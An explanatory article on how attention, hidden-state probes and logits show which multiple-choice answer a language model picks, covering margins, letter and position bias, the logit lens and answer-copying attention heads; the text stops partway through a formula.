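# Attention, hidden-state similarity and logits as signs of which answer a language model is choosing

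## What can be observed when a language model chooses among candidates?

Attention weights, similarities between hidden states, and logits are three kinds of numbers that researchers use to find out which of several possible answers a language model is choosing. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and it answers a multiple-choice question the same way it continues any other text. Attention weights and hidden states are internal to the network, while logits are its output scores. Researchers use these numbers for two purposes that are easy to confuse: predicting which answer the model will give, and judging whether that answer is right, which can't be determined from the answer alone.

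The competing answers are the candidates. The correct one is the gold answer, the one the model outputs is the chosen answer, and the wrong ones are distractors, which test writers often build to look plausible. Take this prompt:

```
Which city is the capital of Australia?
A. Melbourne
B. Canberra
C. Sydney
D. Perth
Answer:
```

The gold answer is B. Suppose a model chooses C, and its logits for the four letters when it answers are 1.0 for A, 3.2 for B, 3.6 for C and 0.4 for D. These figures are invented, and later sections reuse them.

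### From the prompt to a letter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how this architecture works. The model represents each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector at each position. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state, so a model with 28 layers produces 1,120 hidden states for a prompt of 40 tokens.

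Information moves only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at "Canberra" cannot reflect a comparison with "Sydney", which comes a line later. Only positions after the last option can draw on all four candidates. This is why measurements of the choice often involve the final token, here the colon after "Answer".

An attention head computes three vectors from each hidden state, using three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much the first position draws on the second, and the value is the content that passes between them. For a position *m* and the positions *n* up to and including it, the attention weight *a* and the head's output *o* are

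$$a_{m,n}=\frac{\exp(q_m\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le m}\exp(q_m\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_m=\sum_{n\le m}a_{m,n}\,v_n$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product of query and key is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by the total, an operation known as softmax, turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is then a weighted average of value vectors. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, draw attention to the extreme case: when one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the head in effect copies the value vector from that one position. A head at the colon that puts nearly all its weight on the "Sydney" line brings information about that option to the place where the answer is due.

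After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, and obtains a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Softmax preserves order, so the candidate with the highest logit is also the most probable one. In the example that is C.

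Attention heads and feed-forward networks only add to the hidden state, so Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of contributions, one from each component. Attention shapes the hidden states, and the last hidden state determines the logits. If all three signals agree on C, that is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

### Where researchers read each signal

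Logits are the easiest to observe. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) uses the common method of taking the logits for A, B, C and D at the position after the prompt, applying softmax to those four alone, and counting the option with the highest probability as the model's prediction. The difference between two candidates' logits is called a margin, and the next section calculates it for the running example.

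To measure attention to a candidate, researchers add up the attention weights from the final token to each of the candidate's tokens. The sum is the candidate's attention mass. Researchers must choose which tokens to count as part of the candidate. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, averages the attention on the tokens of the option identifier, such as "A" or "B". Tulchinskii and colleagues got better results from the line break after the option, where the model has already processed the option's full text, although in some models the label also worked. They mostly use the QK-score, a query-key product that leaves out the model's encoding of position. Each head in each layer gives a separate score, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 scores per candidate, and some head will look good by luck. Tulchinskii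 and colleagues therefore select the head using 5% of the questions and test it on the rest.

Hidden states are vectors, so researchers need some way of turning them into one number per candidate. They can compare two states for similarity, for instance with the centred cosine, which first removes what all the states have in common. Or they can train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state *r* and computes

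$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w\cdot r+b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples with known labels, while the language model itself stays frozen. With hidden states of only two numbers, a trained probe might have *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A state of (1.0, 0.5) at the end of the "Canberra" line then gives σ(1.0), about 0.73, and a state of (0.5, 1.0) at the end of "Sydney" gives σ(−0.5), about 0.38. This probe would pick B although the model goes on to output C.

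What a probe can detect depends on the token position and layer it reads. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to identify the winning option at several points after the last candidate, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then shuffled the letters, left the option texts in order, and ran the same probes again. In the middle layers, at the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the position of the winning text but no longer its letter. In late layers near the answer, they identified the letter but no longer the position. So a hidden state may carry a choice of content before any state carries a choice of letter, and an experimenter who looks only at the final token will miss the earlier stage. Wong and colleagues caution that a probe shows only that information is present in a form a linear formula can extract.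 Intervention is needed to determine whether the model uses that information.

### Three settings in which candidates compete

The Australia question lists all the candidates in the prompt, each with a letter, and the model outputs a letter. Attention, hidden-state similarity and logits can all be measured in this format, but the model also has to match its chosen answer to that answer's letter.

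In cloze scoring there are no letters. The experimenter appends each full answer string to the question, one at a time, and asks how probable the model finds it. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write the score of candidate *i*, made up of tokens *j*, after the context *x* as

$$\ell_i=\sum_j \log P(a_i^{\,j}\mid x,\,a_i^{<j})$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise the total and long answers start at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of characters or tokens. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the string has without the question, in case "Sydney" scores well because it is a common word. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options cannot matter, because the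 model sees only one at a time. For the same reason, no final token attends to all four options, so there is no attention mass to divide among them, and the hidden states come from four separate runs. Qian and colleagues also describe a hybrid that lists the options without labels and scores the full strings.

The format can change which candidate a model chooses. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks in both formats, without worked examples in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a story, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Claims about a model's choice therefore need to specify the format, and a signal validated under one format may not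 indicate the choice under the other.

In the third setting, the prompt assigns values to names and later asks for the value of one name. The candidates are the possible values. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use prompts that give KEY1 = [apple], then hundreds of tokens of filler, then KEY2 = [banana], and finally ask for KEY1. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, pair eight entities with eight obligations, insert 64 random tokens, and ask for the obligation of one entity. They draw new pairs on every trial, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training, and gaps in what it learned cannot explain an error. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes retrieval of such values by the position of the pair, by the queried name, and by a pointer to the value itself.

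Chance level depends on what counts as a candidate. Ravulapalli and colleagues take the highest logit over a pool of 25 obligation words as the choice, which makes chance 0.04, but they compare their probe with the stricter baseline of 0.125, the rate of guessing among the eight words in the prompt. A model may also output something that is not a candidate. Karim and colleagues therefore separate the best candidate from the best token overall, and count failing to produce any candidate as a different kind of error from picking the wrong one. When the candidates are letters, a model can similarly begin with "The" instead of "C", and a method that looks only at the four letters' logits cannot detect this.

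### Tracking the choice and tracking correctness

A signal that is strongest on one candidate may be tracking the model's chosen answer or the correct answer. When the model is right, these are the same candidate, so data from correct answers can't show which one the signal tracks, however much data there is. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and an attention head always favours the answer the model goes on to output. The head will favour the correct answer on those 90 questions and a wrong answer on the other ten. It adds nothing to what the output already shows, even though its 90% accuracy makes it look like a good detector of truth.

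In the running example, the model chooses C although the correct answer is B, so a signal tracks the choice if it peaks on C and correctness if it peaks on B. A flat signal, which has nearly the same value for all four candidates, identifies neither.

Published work does not always distinguish the correct option from the option the model chooses. Wong and colleagues label the correct option 1 when training their probe, but describe the training task as predicting the option "the model will select as correct". Their data come from ARC-Easy, where the models of Lee and colleagues averaged 89.1% accuracy with letters, so the two descriptions pick out the same option for most questions. The questions that matter here are the remaining ones, where the model chooses a wrong option.

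Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used arithmetic for a cleaner test in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B IT 800 sums of three-digit numbers, chosen so that half of its answers were wrong. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model would output and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. A probe that only tracked the output would match the true digit about half the time, but the best probes of both kinds passed 90% in late layers. The two input numbers were already readable at layer 5, while the true sum became readable only much deeper in the network, which suggests that the probes had not simply learned to add. The researchers interpret the results as showing that the hidden states contain partial and noisy information about the right answer that the model fails to use in its output.

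Attention in some heads can show which option a model is choosing, even when that option is wrong. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied four-option questions that models answered correctly until a misleading passage changed their answer. A few attention heads in the middle layers copied whichever option they attended to, and when the passage misled the model, their attention had moved to the wrong option.

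A signal may also always point at the chosen answer, but more weakly when that answer is wrong. Its direction then tracks the choice, and its size carries some information about correctness. Researchers measure how well the size separates correct answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) defines the AUROC as the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

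An advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Wong and colleagues use it to compare options within a test where three in four are wrong. A rule that called every option wrong would be 75% accurate on that test but would have an AUROC of 0.5. However, AUROC doesn't show why a score ranks answers well. Hard questions produce more errors, so a score that responds only to difficulty will get a respectable AUROC without reflecting anything about the particular answer. Kirin controls for this by comparing two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, a probe on the early hidden states scored the right answer higher 74% of the time.

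## What do the output logits show about the choice?

Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the output already shows which logit was highest. The additional information in the logits is how far the chosen answer was ahead of the others.

### Margins and entropy

In the Australia example the logits are 1.0 for A, 3.2 for B, 3.6 for C and 0.4 for D. Softmax over the four letters gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.38, 0.56 and 0.02, and the model outputs C. The top-two margin is the chosen candidate's logit minus the runner-up's, here 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4. Softmax divides every candidate by the same total, and that total cancels in a comparison of two candidates:

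$$\frac{P(C)}{P(B)}=e^{z_C-z_B}=e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$$

A margin of 0.4 means odds of about 1.5 to 1 for C over B. A margin of 0 is a tie, and a margin of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

Because the softmax total cancels, the margin is the same whether the softmax runs over four letters or the whole vocabulary, and log-probabilities work as well as logits. This helps with commercial models, which rarely expose raw logits. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, and the answer letters were consistently among them. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 offered nothing comparable. When log-probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues did this with 100 samples from gpt-3.5-turbo in *Large Language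 Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). Counting works when the model picks the candidates at similar rates, but it is too coarse for candidates that the model almost never picks.

The gold margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers. In the example it is 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4. The gold margin equals the top-two margin when the model is right, but when the model is wrong it is negative and can be much further from zero. If the correct answer had been D, the top-two margin would still be 0.4 but the gold margin would be 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2. A small top-two margin therefore shows that two candidates were close, but not that either was correct. Computing the gold margin requires knowing the correct answer, so it can be used to analyse errors but not to predict them.

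Entropy summarises all the candidates at once. For candidate probabilities *p*, it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

measured in bits. It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 2 when four candidates share it equally. The example comes to about 1.31 bits. Now suppose that A and D had logits of 3.2 as well. The top-two margin would stay at 0.4, but the entropy would rise to about 1.98 bits, close to the maximum. The margin can't distinguish hesitation between two answers from hesitation among four, while entropy can.

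The gap between the top two probabilities and the entropy often perform similarly in practice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, asking every question several times with the options rotated. It examined whether the logits under the original order could identify the questions a model would answer differently under another order. A small gap and high entropy each identified these questions with a median AUROC of 0.848. The gap separated these questions well from those on which the model always chose the right option (0.877), but less well from those on which it always chose the same wrong option (0.697).

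### Whether the model is answering at all

Since the letters' logits alone cannot reveal a reply that begins with "The", researchers also need to compare the best candidate with the best token outside the candidate set *C*. The answer-mode margin does so:

$$\max_{v\in C} z_v-\max_{x\notin C} z_x$$

If "The" has a logit of 5.0 in the Australia example, the answer-mode margin is 3.6 − 5.0 = −1.4, and the model does not output a letter. If the logit of "The" is 2.0 instead, the margin is 1.6, and the model outputs C. Karim and colleagues call the answer-mode margin GateGap and the gold margin ValueGap. The signs of the two margins show whether the model failed to produce any candidate or chose a wrong one. These failures need different remedies, since a missing candidate points to a problem with format or instructions.

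Another way to check is to add up the probabilities of all the candidates, a sum that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the option mass in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asks how many readers out of 100 would answer correctly, and allows only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a forecast. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The median option mass of the five permitted numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵, but softmax over those numbers still produced a forecast every time. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked the readers' correct answers above their wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.493, no better than guessing.

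Guo and colleagues fixed this by starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and reading the probabilities after those words. Option mass then rose from below one half to above it on all nine models they tested, and the average AUROC for the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.615.

A low option mass is a warning sign, but comparing the candidates can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined a software library's confidence score, which is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the Qwen3 models. The library's score ranked answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.473. Comparing only "True" with "False" at the same position gave an AUROC of 0.860. The researchers could only find out which score worked by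 testing both against known answers.

Option mass also varies a great deal between models and prompts. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which whole numbers models pick when they are free to choose, measured the probability of getting a valid bare number. For choices among 30 numbers, this probability ranged from 0.21 to nearly 1 in the instruction-tuned conditions that the study kept for its main comparisons. It fell below 0.0001 for Mistral-7B-Instruct with the start of the reply filled in, so filling in the start of a reply does not always make a valid answer likely.

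If all the candidates begin with the same token, such as a space, their first-token scores are identical and can't show which one the model prefers. In one prompt for grading summaries, Guo and colleagues added a space before each of five possible grades, and option mass on Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But the five grades now shared the space as their first token, so the score couldn't distinguish between them.

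### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A candidate with a large answer-mode margin may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token is an article, but it matches the label of option A, so a program that reads only that token records A even though the sentence names C.

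*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the highest-scoring answer letter at the first token with the option that a trained classifier extracted from the full reply, for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the models were told to give only a single letter. The two answers still differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7b. The first-token method also understated the accuracy of Llama2-7b-Chat, at 34.9% compared with 41.0% for its written answers.

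On survey questions about public issues, the option with the highest first-token logit differed from Llama2-7b-Chat's written answer more than 60% of the time, in large part because the model refused to answer. A sample answer in the prompt also caused mismatches by shifting the logits toward its letter. When Wang and colleagues included "Answer: C", the first-token method assigned C to Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

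In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) extended this comparison and concluded that instruction-tuned models choose more robustly than first-token tests had suggested.

These models are now old, and the mismatch does not always occur. Guo and colleagues also had the Qwen3 models answer reading-comprehension questions directly, with a plain request for a letter. The highest-scoring letter matched the written answer on every passage where the researchers could extract one. The same models failed badly on the forecasting prompt, so the prompt matters at least as much as the model. When a model reasons in text before answering, the token after the prompt is not an answer letter, so a researcher has to read the letter logits later, where the model's answer appears.

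### Preferences for letters and positions

If the first token is a letter and matches the written answer, the logits correctly show which letter the model chose, but the model may have chosen it for reasons that have little to do with the text beside it. Zheng and colleagues call a tendency to choose certain letters "selection bias". They measured it by moving every correct answer on MMLU to the same position. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all the correct answers at A, and 41.2% with all of them at D. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the scores ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

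A model that favours D may be biased toward the letter or toward the last position, and its answers to ordinary prompts can't show which. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so that any letter could label any position. In another test they removed the letters and had the model give the option's text. For each letter or position, they calculated the share of questions with the correct answer there that the model got right, and they used the standard deviation of the four shares as the measure of bias. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the letters were evidently the main source of this model's bias. Several other models, including llama-30B, still had a pronounced position bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias slightly increased.

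The most direct correction is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities of each option's text. With four options, four rotations are enough to put every text beside every letter once, but the cost is four times as high. Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation), assumes that the observed probability of letter *i* in rotation *s* is proportional to a product of two parts:

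$$P_{\text{observed}}(i\mid s)\propto P_{\text{prior}}(i)\,P_{\text{content}}(o_{i,s})$$

Here *o* is the option text that stands beside letter *i* in that rotation. The prior is the model's preference for the letter whatever it labels, and the content term is its preference for the text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over all *n* rotations each letter meets each text exactly once, so the content terms add up to the same amount for every letter. What remains is the letter preference:

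$$P_{\text{prior}}(i)=\mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_s\log P_{\text{observed}}(i\mid s)\Big)$$

PriDe can be used without knowing the correct answers. It estimates the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides it out of the model's probabilities on the rest, which are run only once. With four options, this takes about 15% more model runs than asking every question once.

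In the Australia example, suppose the estimated prior is 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.35 for C and 0.25 for D. Dividing the model's probabilities by this prior and rescaling gives B a probability of about 0.50 and C about 0.42, so the corrected choice is Canberra. The choice changes because the prior favours C over B by log(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, which is more than the 0.4 gap between their logits. The correction estimates which text the model would favour if letters made no difference, but the model still outputs C.

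This also explains why small margins are fragile. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and that the new answer had usually been among the top two. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off, rotating the options among the letters. It answered A in all four rotations, choosing heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. In the three rotations where A was wrong, it gave A a probability of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68, and "heat" had the rest. The top-two logit margins were therefore about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.75, which could be mistaken for a mild preference for an answer but reflected a preference for the letter A.

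### Whether the bias persists

Ok and colleagues found that letter and order effects were still large in open-weight models in 2026. Moving the correct answer from the best letter to the worst changed accuracy by an average of 16.7 points on questions with at least three options. They compared PriDe with a method that runs each question twice, with the options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option's text.

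| Method | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in share of questions always answered with the same wrong option (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe spread the unstable answers more evenly across the options, but almost as many answers as before still changed with the order. If its assumptions held exactly and it used each question's own prior, the answers would agree in every order. In practice it uses one average prior for all questions, and Ok and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining instability this causes. Multiplying the probabilities from the two orders did make answers more stable. But much of the added stability came from settling on a wrong option, so an answer that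 stays the same after reordering isn't necessarily correct.

Larger models are less affected by the position of the correct answer, with exceptions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answers on MMLU through all four positions and scored the generated answer, so their results don't depend on reading logits. With direct answers and no worked examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the variation to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues describe models with an extended thinking mode as nearly immune, based on tests of two DeepSeek models. Zheng and colleagues (2023), however, found that step-by-step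 prompting did little to reduce the bias in gpt-3.5-turbo.

The problem also turns up in ordinary engineering work. *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions from scientific papers, chose D on 22 of 50 questions, although its accuracy of 84% had looked unremarkable. Its developers asked each question again with the texts in other positions and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed, so this is more an illustration than a test.

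Rotating the options does not control for the style of their labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* varied labels, brackets and separators in 48 combinations while controlling for order. On one set of image questions, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first among seven models. Tokenisation was part of the cause. Some models encode "(A" as a single token, so the token "A" that they are supposed to output never appears in the prompt, and accuracy dropped in several of these models. A letter's logit may therefore be low because of the punctuation around the label in the prompt.

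### Length effects in full-string scores

Scoring the full text of each option avoids relying on answer letters, but the scores then depend on how many tokens each option has. Suppose "Sydney" is one token with a log-probability of −1.5, and "Canberra" is three tokens with −1.4, −0.2 and −0.1. The totals are −1.5 and −1.7, so Sydney scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.5 and about −0.57, so Canberra scores higher. Neither result clearly shows which answer the model prefers. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it raises Canberra's score because the later tokens are easy to predict once the word has begun. A margin between string scores therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scoring rule.

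When Zheng and colleagues removed the answer letters from the questions and used length-normalised string scores for open-source models, accuracy usually fell. Normalisation can also leave a severe bias unchanged. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a logic test in which the string scores of Qwen3.5-9B selected "unknown" for 99.9% of the questions, with or without normalisation.

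### Reading logits from earlier layers

All the logits so far come from the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, produces logits for earlier layers as well. It takes the hidden state *h* at layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one, applying the model's own final rescaling step and its unembedding matrix *W*:

$$z^{(\ell)}=W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

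The method works at all because every layer adds to the same running vector, so an earlier state has the right length and may already contain part of the final answer. It needs no training. Each row of *W* belongs to one token, and, leaving aside any constant that a model adds to a token's score, the margin between C and B at a layer is

$$z_C^{(\ell)}-z_B^{(\ell)}=(w_C-w_B)\cdot\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

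A researcher can plot this number layer by layer and see when the final choice takes the lead. In the Australia example, B might lead C by 0.6 at layer 20 of 28, then trail it by 0.1 at layer 24 and by 0.4 at the end.

Such a plot does not establish that the model found the right answer and then dropped it, because the formula measures the hidden state along only one direction, the difference between the rows for C and B. Training fits those rows to the last layer's states. An intermediate layer may represent the same information in another direction, and its candidate logits would then be flat or misleading. A model can also choose the content of an answer before its letter, as in Wong and colleagues' experiment, so the lens may show no preference among the letters in the middle layers even if the model has already settled on an option. Any built-in bias toward a letter in the unembedding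 also affects the lens.

Yan and colleagues found that a hidden state can contain the answer even when the unembedding doesn't recover it. They used questions with three possible labels (true, false and unknown) and examined the hidden state just before the label. On questions like those used to train a linear probe, Qwen3.5-9B's own output matrix picked the right label 57.3% of the time, while the probe reached 97.2% at the same position. For Qwen3.5-2B the figures were 33.3%, which is chance, and 91.8%. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, but it shows that weak candidate logits are poor evidence that a hidden state lacks the answer. The tuned lens, a later variant of the logit lens, trains a separate linear map for each layer and applies it before the unembedding. This reduces the mismatch between layers, but the readings then depend partly on the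 added training, as they do with a probe.

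## Does attention show which candidate is being chosen?

Only a few attention heads show which candidate the model is choosing. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and at the colon after "Answer" each distributes its attention over the prompt differently. Reading the model's choice from attention therefore requires deciding how to measure attention to a candidate and which heads to measure it in.

### Attention mass

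A candidate's attention mass in head *h* of layer *l* is

$$M_i^{(l,h)}=\sum_{t\in T_i}a_{N,t}^{(l,h)}$$

where *N* is the position that attends and $T_i$ is the set of tokens that count as candidate *i*. Suppose one head at the colon in the Australia example puts 0.04 of its attention on A, 0.07 on B, 0.11 on C and 0.02 on D. This head favours Sydney, as the output does. A different choice of *N*, of $T_i$ or of the head might have given another result.

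When a model has to answer immediately with a letter, researchers usually take the last token of the prompt as *N*. Other tasks need a different position. In *Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Winograd Schemas*, Klein and Nabi (2021) used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", where the candidates are the two nouns. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and measured the attention from the blank to each noun. Their model, RoBERTa, processes text in both directions, so a candidate can come before or after the blank.

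Tulchinskii and colleagues mostly use the line break after an option as $T_i$, but in Llama 3.1 8B the full stop just before it also worked well. The option's letter was almost useless when the prompt had no worked examples, but some heads did well with it when there were five. Averaging over all the tokens of the option's text worked poorly.

If $T_i$ covers the whole text of an option, the option's length also affects its attention mass. An option of ten tokens with a weight of 0.01 each has a mass of 0.10, while an option of two tokens with a weight of 0.04 each has a mass of 0.08. The longer option therefore ranks higher by total mass but lower by average weight per token. Counting only one token per option, such as the line break, avoids this problem.

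### Attention sinks and position effects

The attention weights of a head sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. In many language models, much of this spare attention goes to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In the example, the four candidates received a total attention weight of only 0.24, and a sink could easily account for most of the remaining 0.76.

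Because of sinks, attention masses vary between heads and between questions for reasons unrelated to the options. Dividing each candidate's mass by the total for all candidates removes this variation, and the masses in the example become 0.17, 0.29, 0.46 and 0.08. But the division can make noise look like a preference. Suppose a head puts 0.002 on C, 0.001 on each of the other options, and the rest on the sink. After the division, C has 0.40 and each other option has 0.20, although almost nothing from any option reaches the head's output. A researcher therefore also needs to know the candidates' total mass.

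Attention also depends on where an option stands. Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The rotation acts on pairs of numbers. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position *m*, the score between a query at *m* and a key at *n* is

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k)$$

so it depends on the two vectors and on the distance between them. If *q* and *k* are both (1, 0), their product is 1 without rotation, but only 0.5 at a distance that corresponds to 60 degrees. A real head has many such pairs, which rotate at different speeds, so attention doesn't simply decline with distance. Still, two options with identical keys can receive different amounts of attention because one of them is closer to the end of the prompt.

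### Copy heads in questions about images

The attention margin is the attention on the most-attended candidate minus the attention on the runner-up, which is 0.04 in the example. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* uses it to study why Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, is more accurate with some option labels than with others. The researchers labelled the options with capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals, all with the same punctuation. For each head, they computed the margin between the two most-attended labels and averaged it over V*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images.

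They then listed the ten heads with the largest average margins for each kind of label. Four heads appeared on all four lists. The researchers call them copy heads, because a head that puts its weight on one label can copy that label towards the output.

With lowercase letters, the margins of the four heads added up to 0.651, and the model answered 80.1% of the V*Bench questions correctly. With Roman numerals, the sum was 0.499 and the accuracy 74.3%. The names of Greek letters, which the researchers added as an unfamiliar kind of label, fell in between on both measures. Across the five kinds of label, the correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.934. On A-OKVQA, a second set of image questions that the researchers had not used to select the heads, it was 0.930 across four kinds of label.

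These correlations compare kinds of label, not individual questions. Accuracy is higher with labels that attract more decisive attention, but this doesn't show that a large margin on one question makes its answer more likely to be right. Each correlation also uses very few points. With four points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

The selection of heads also has a weakness, because it didn't account for which label received the attention. A head that always attended to the first label would have a large margin but be useless as a sign of the model's choice.

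### The Correct Letter heads of Chinchilla

An earlier study by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found similar heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter text model from DeepMind. The researchers examined how the model gets from an answer's text to its letter. On six MMLU topics where the model does well, they computed how much each component directly adds to the correct letter's logit, relative to the average for the four letters. 45 components, including 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

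To see what these heads do, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. A position with a large weight but a short value vector adds little to a head's output, so this measure reduces the prominence of sinks that contribute nothing. The heads fell into four loose groups. Some attended to all the letters about equally, some mostly to one fixed letter, and some to the last few tokens of the prompt. The rest, which the researchers called Correct Letter heads, attended to the letter of the correct option.

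It is surprising that these heads attend to letters, because a letter comes before its option's text, so the hidden state at "B" cannot contain "Canberra". Lieberum and colleagues traced the information about which option is right to other heads, which they call content gatherers. These attend from the final token to the correct option's text and bring information about it back. A Correct Letter head in a later layer then uses this information in its query to find the matching letter. This order agrees with the results of Wong and colleagues, whose probes detected a choice of content before a choice of letter. Attention to an option's text and attention to its letter can therefore reflect different stages of the same choice.

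Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the queries and keys of the Correct Letter heads contain. They collected them from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average over all prompts, marked μ, and the remainder, marked δ. The dot product of a query and a key is then

$$q\cdot k=(q_\mu+q_\delta)\cdot(k_\mu+k_\delta)$$

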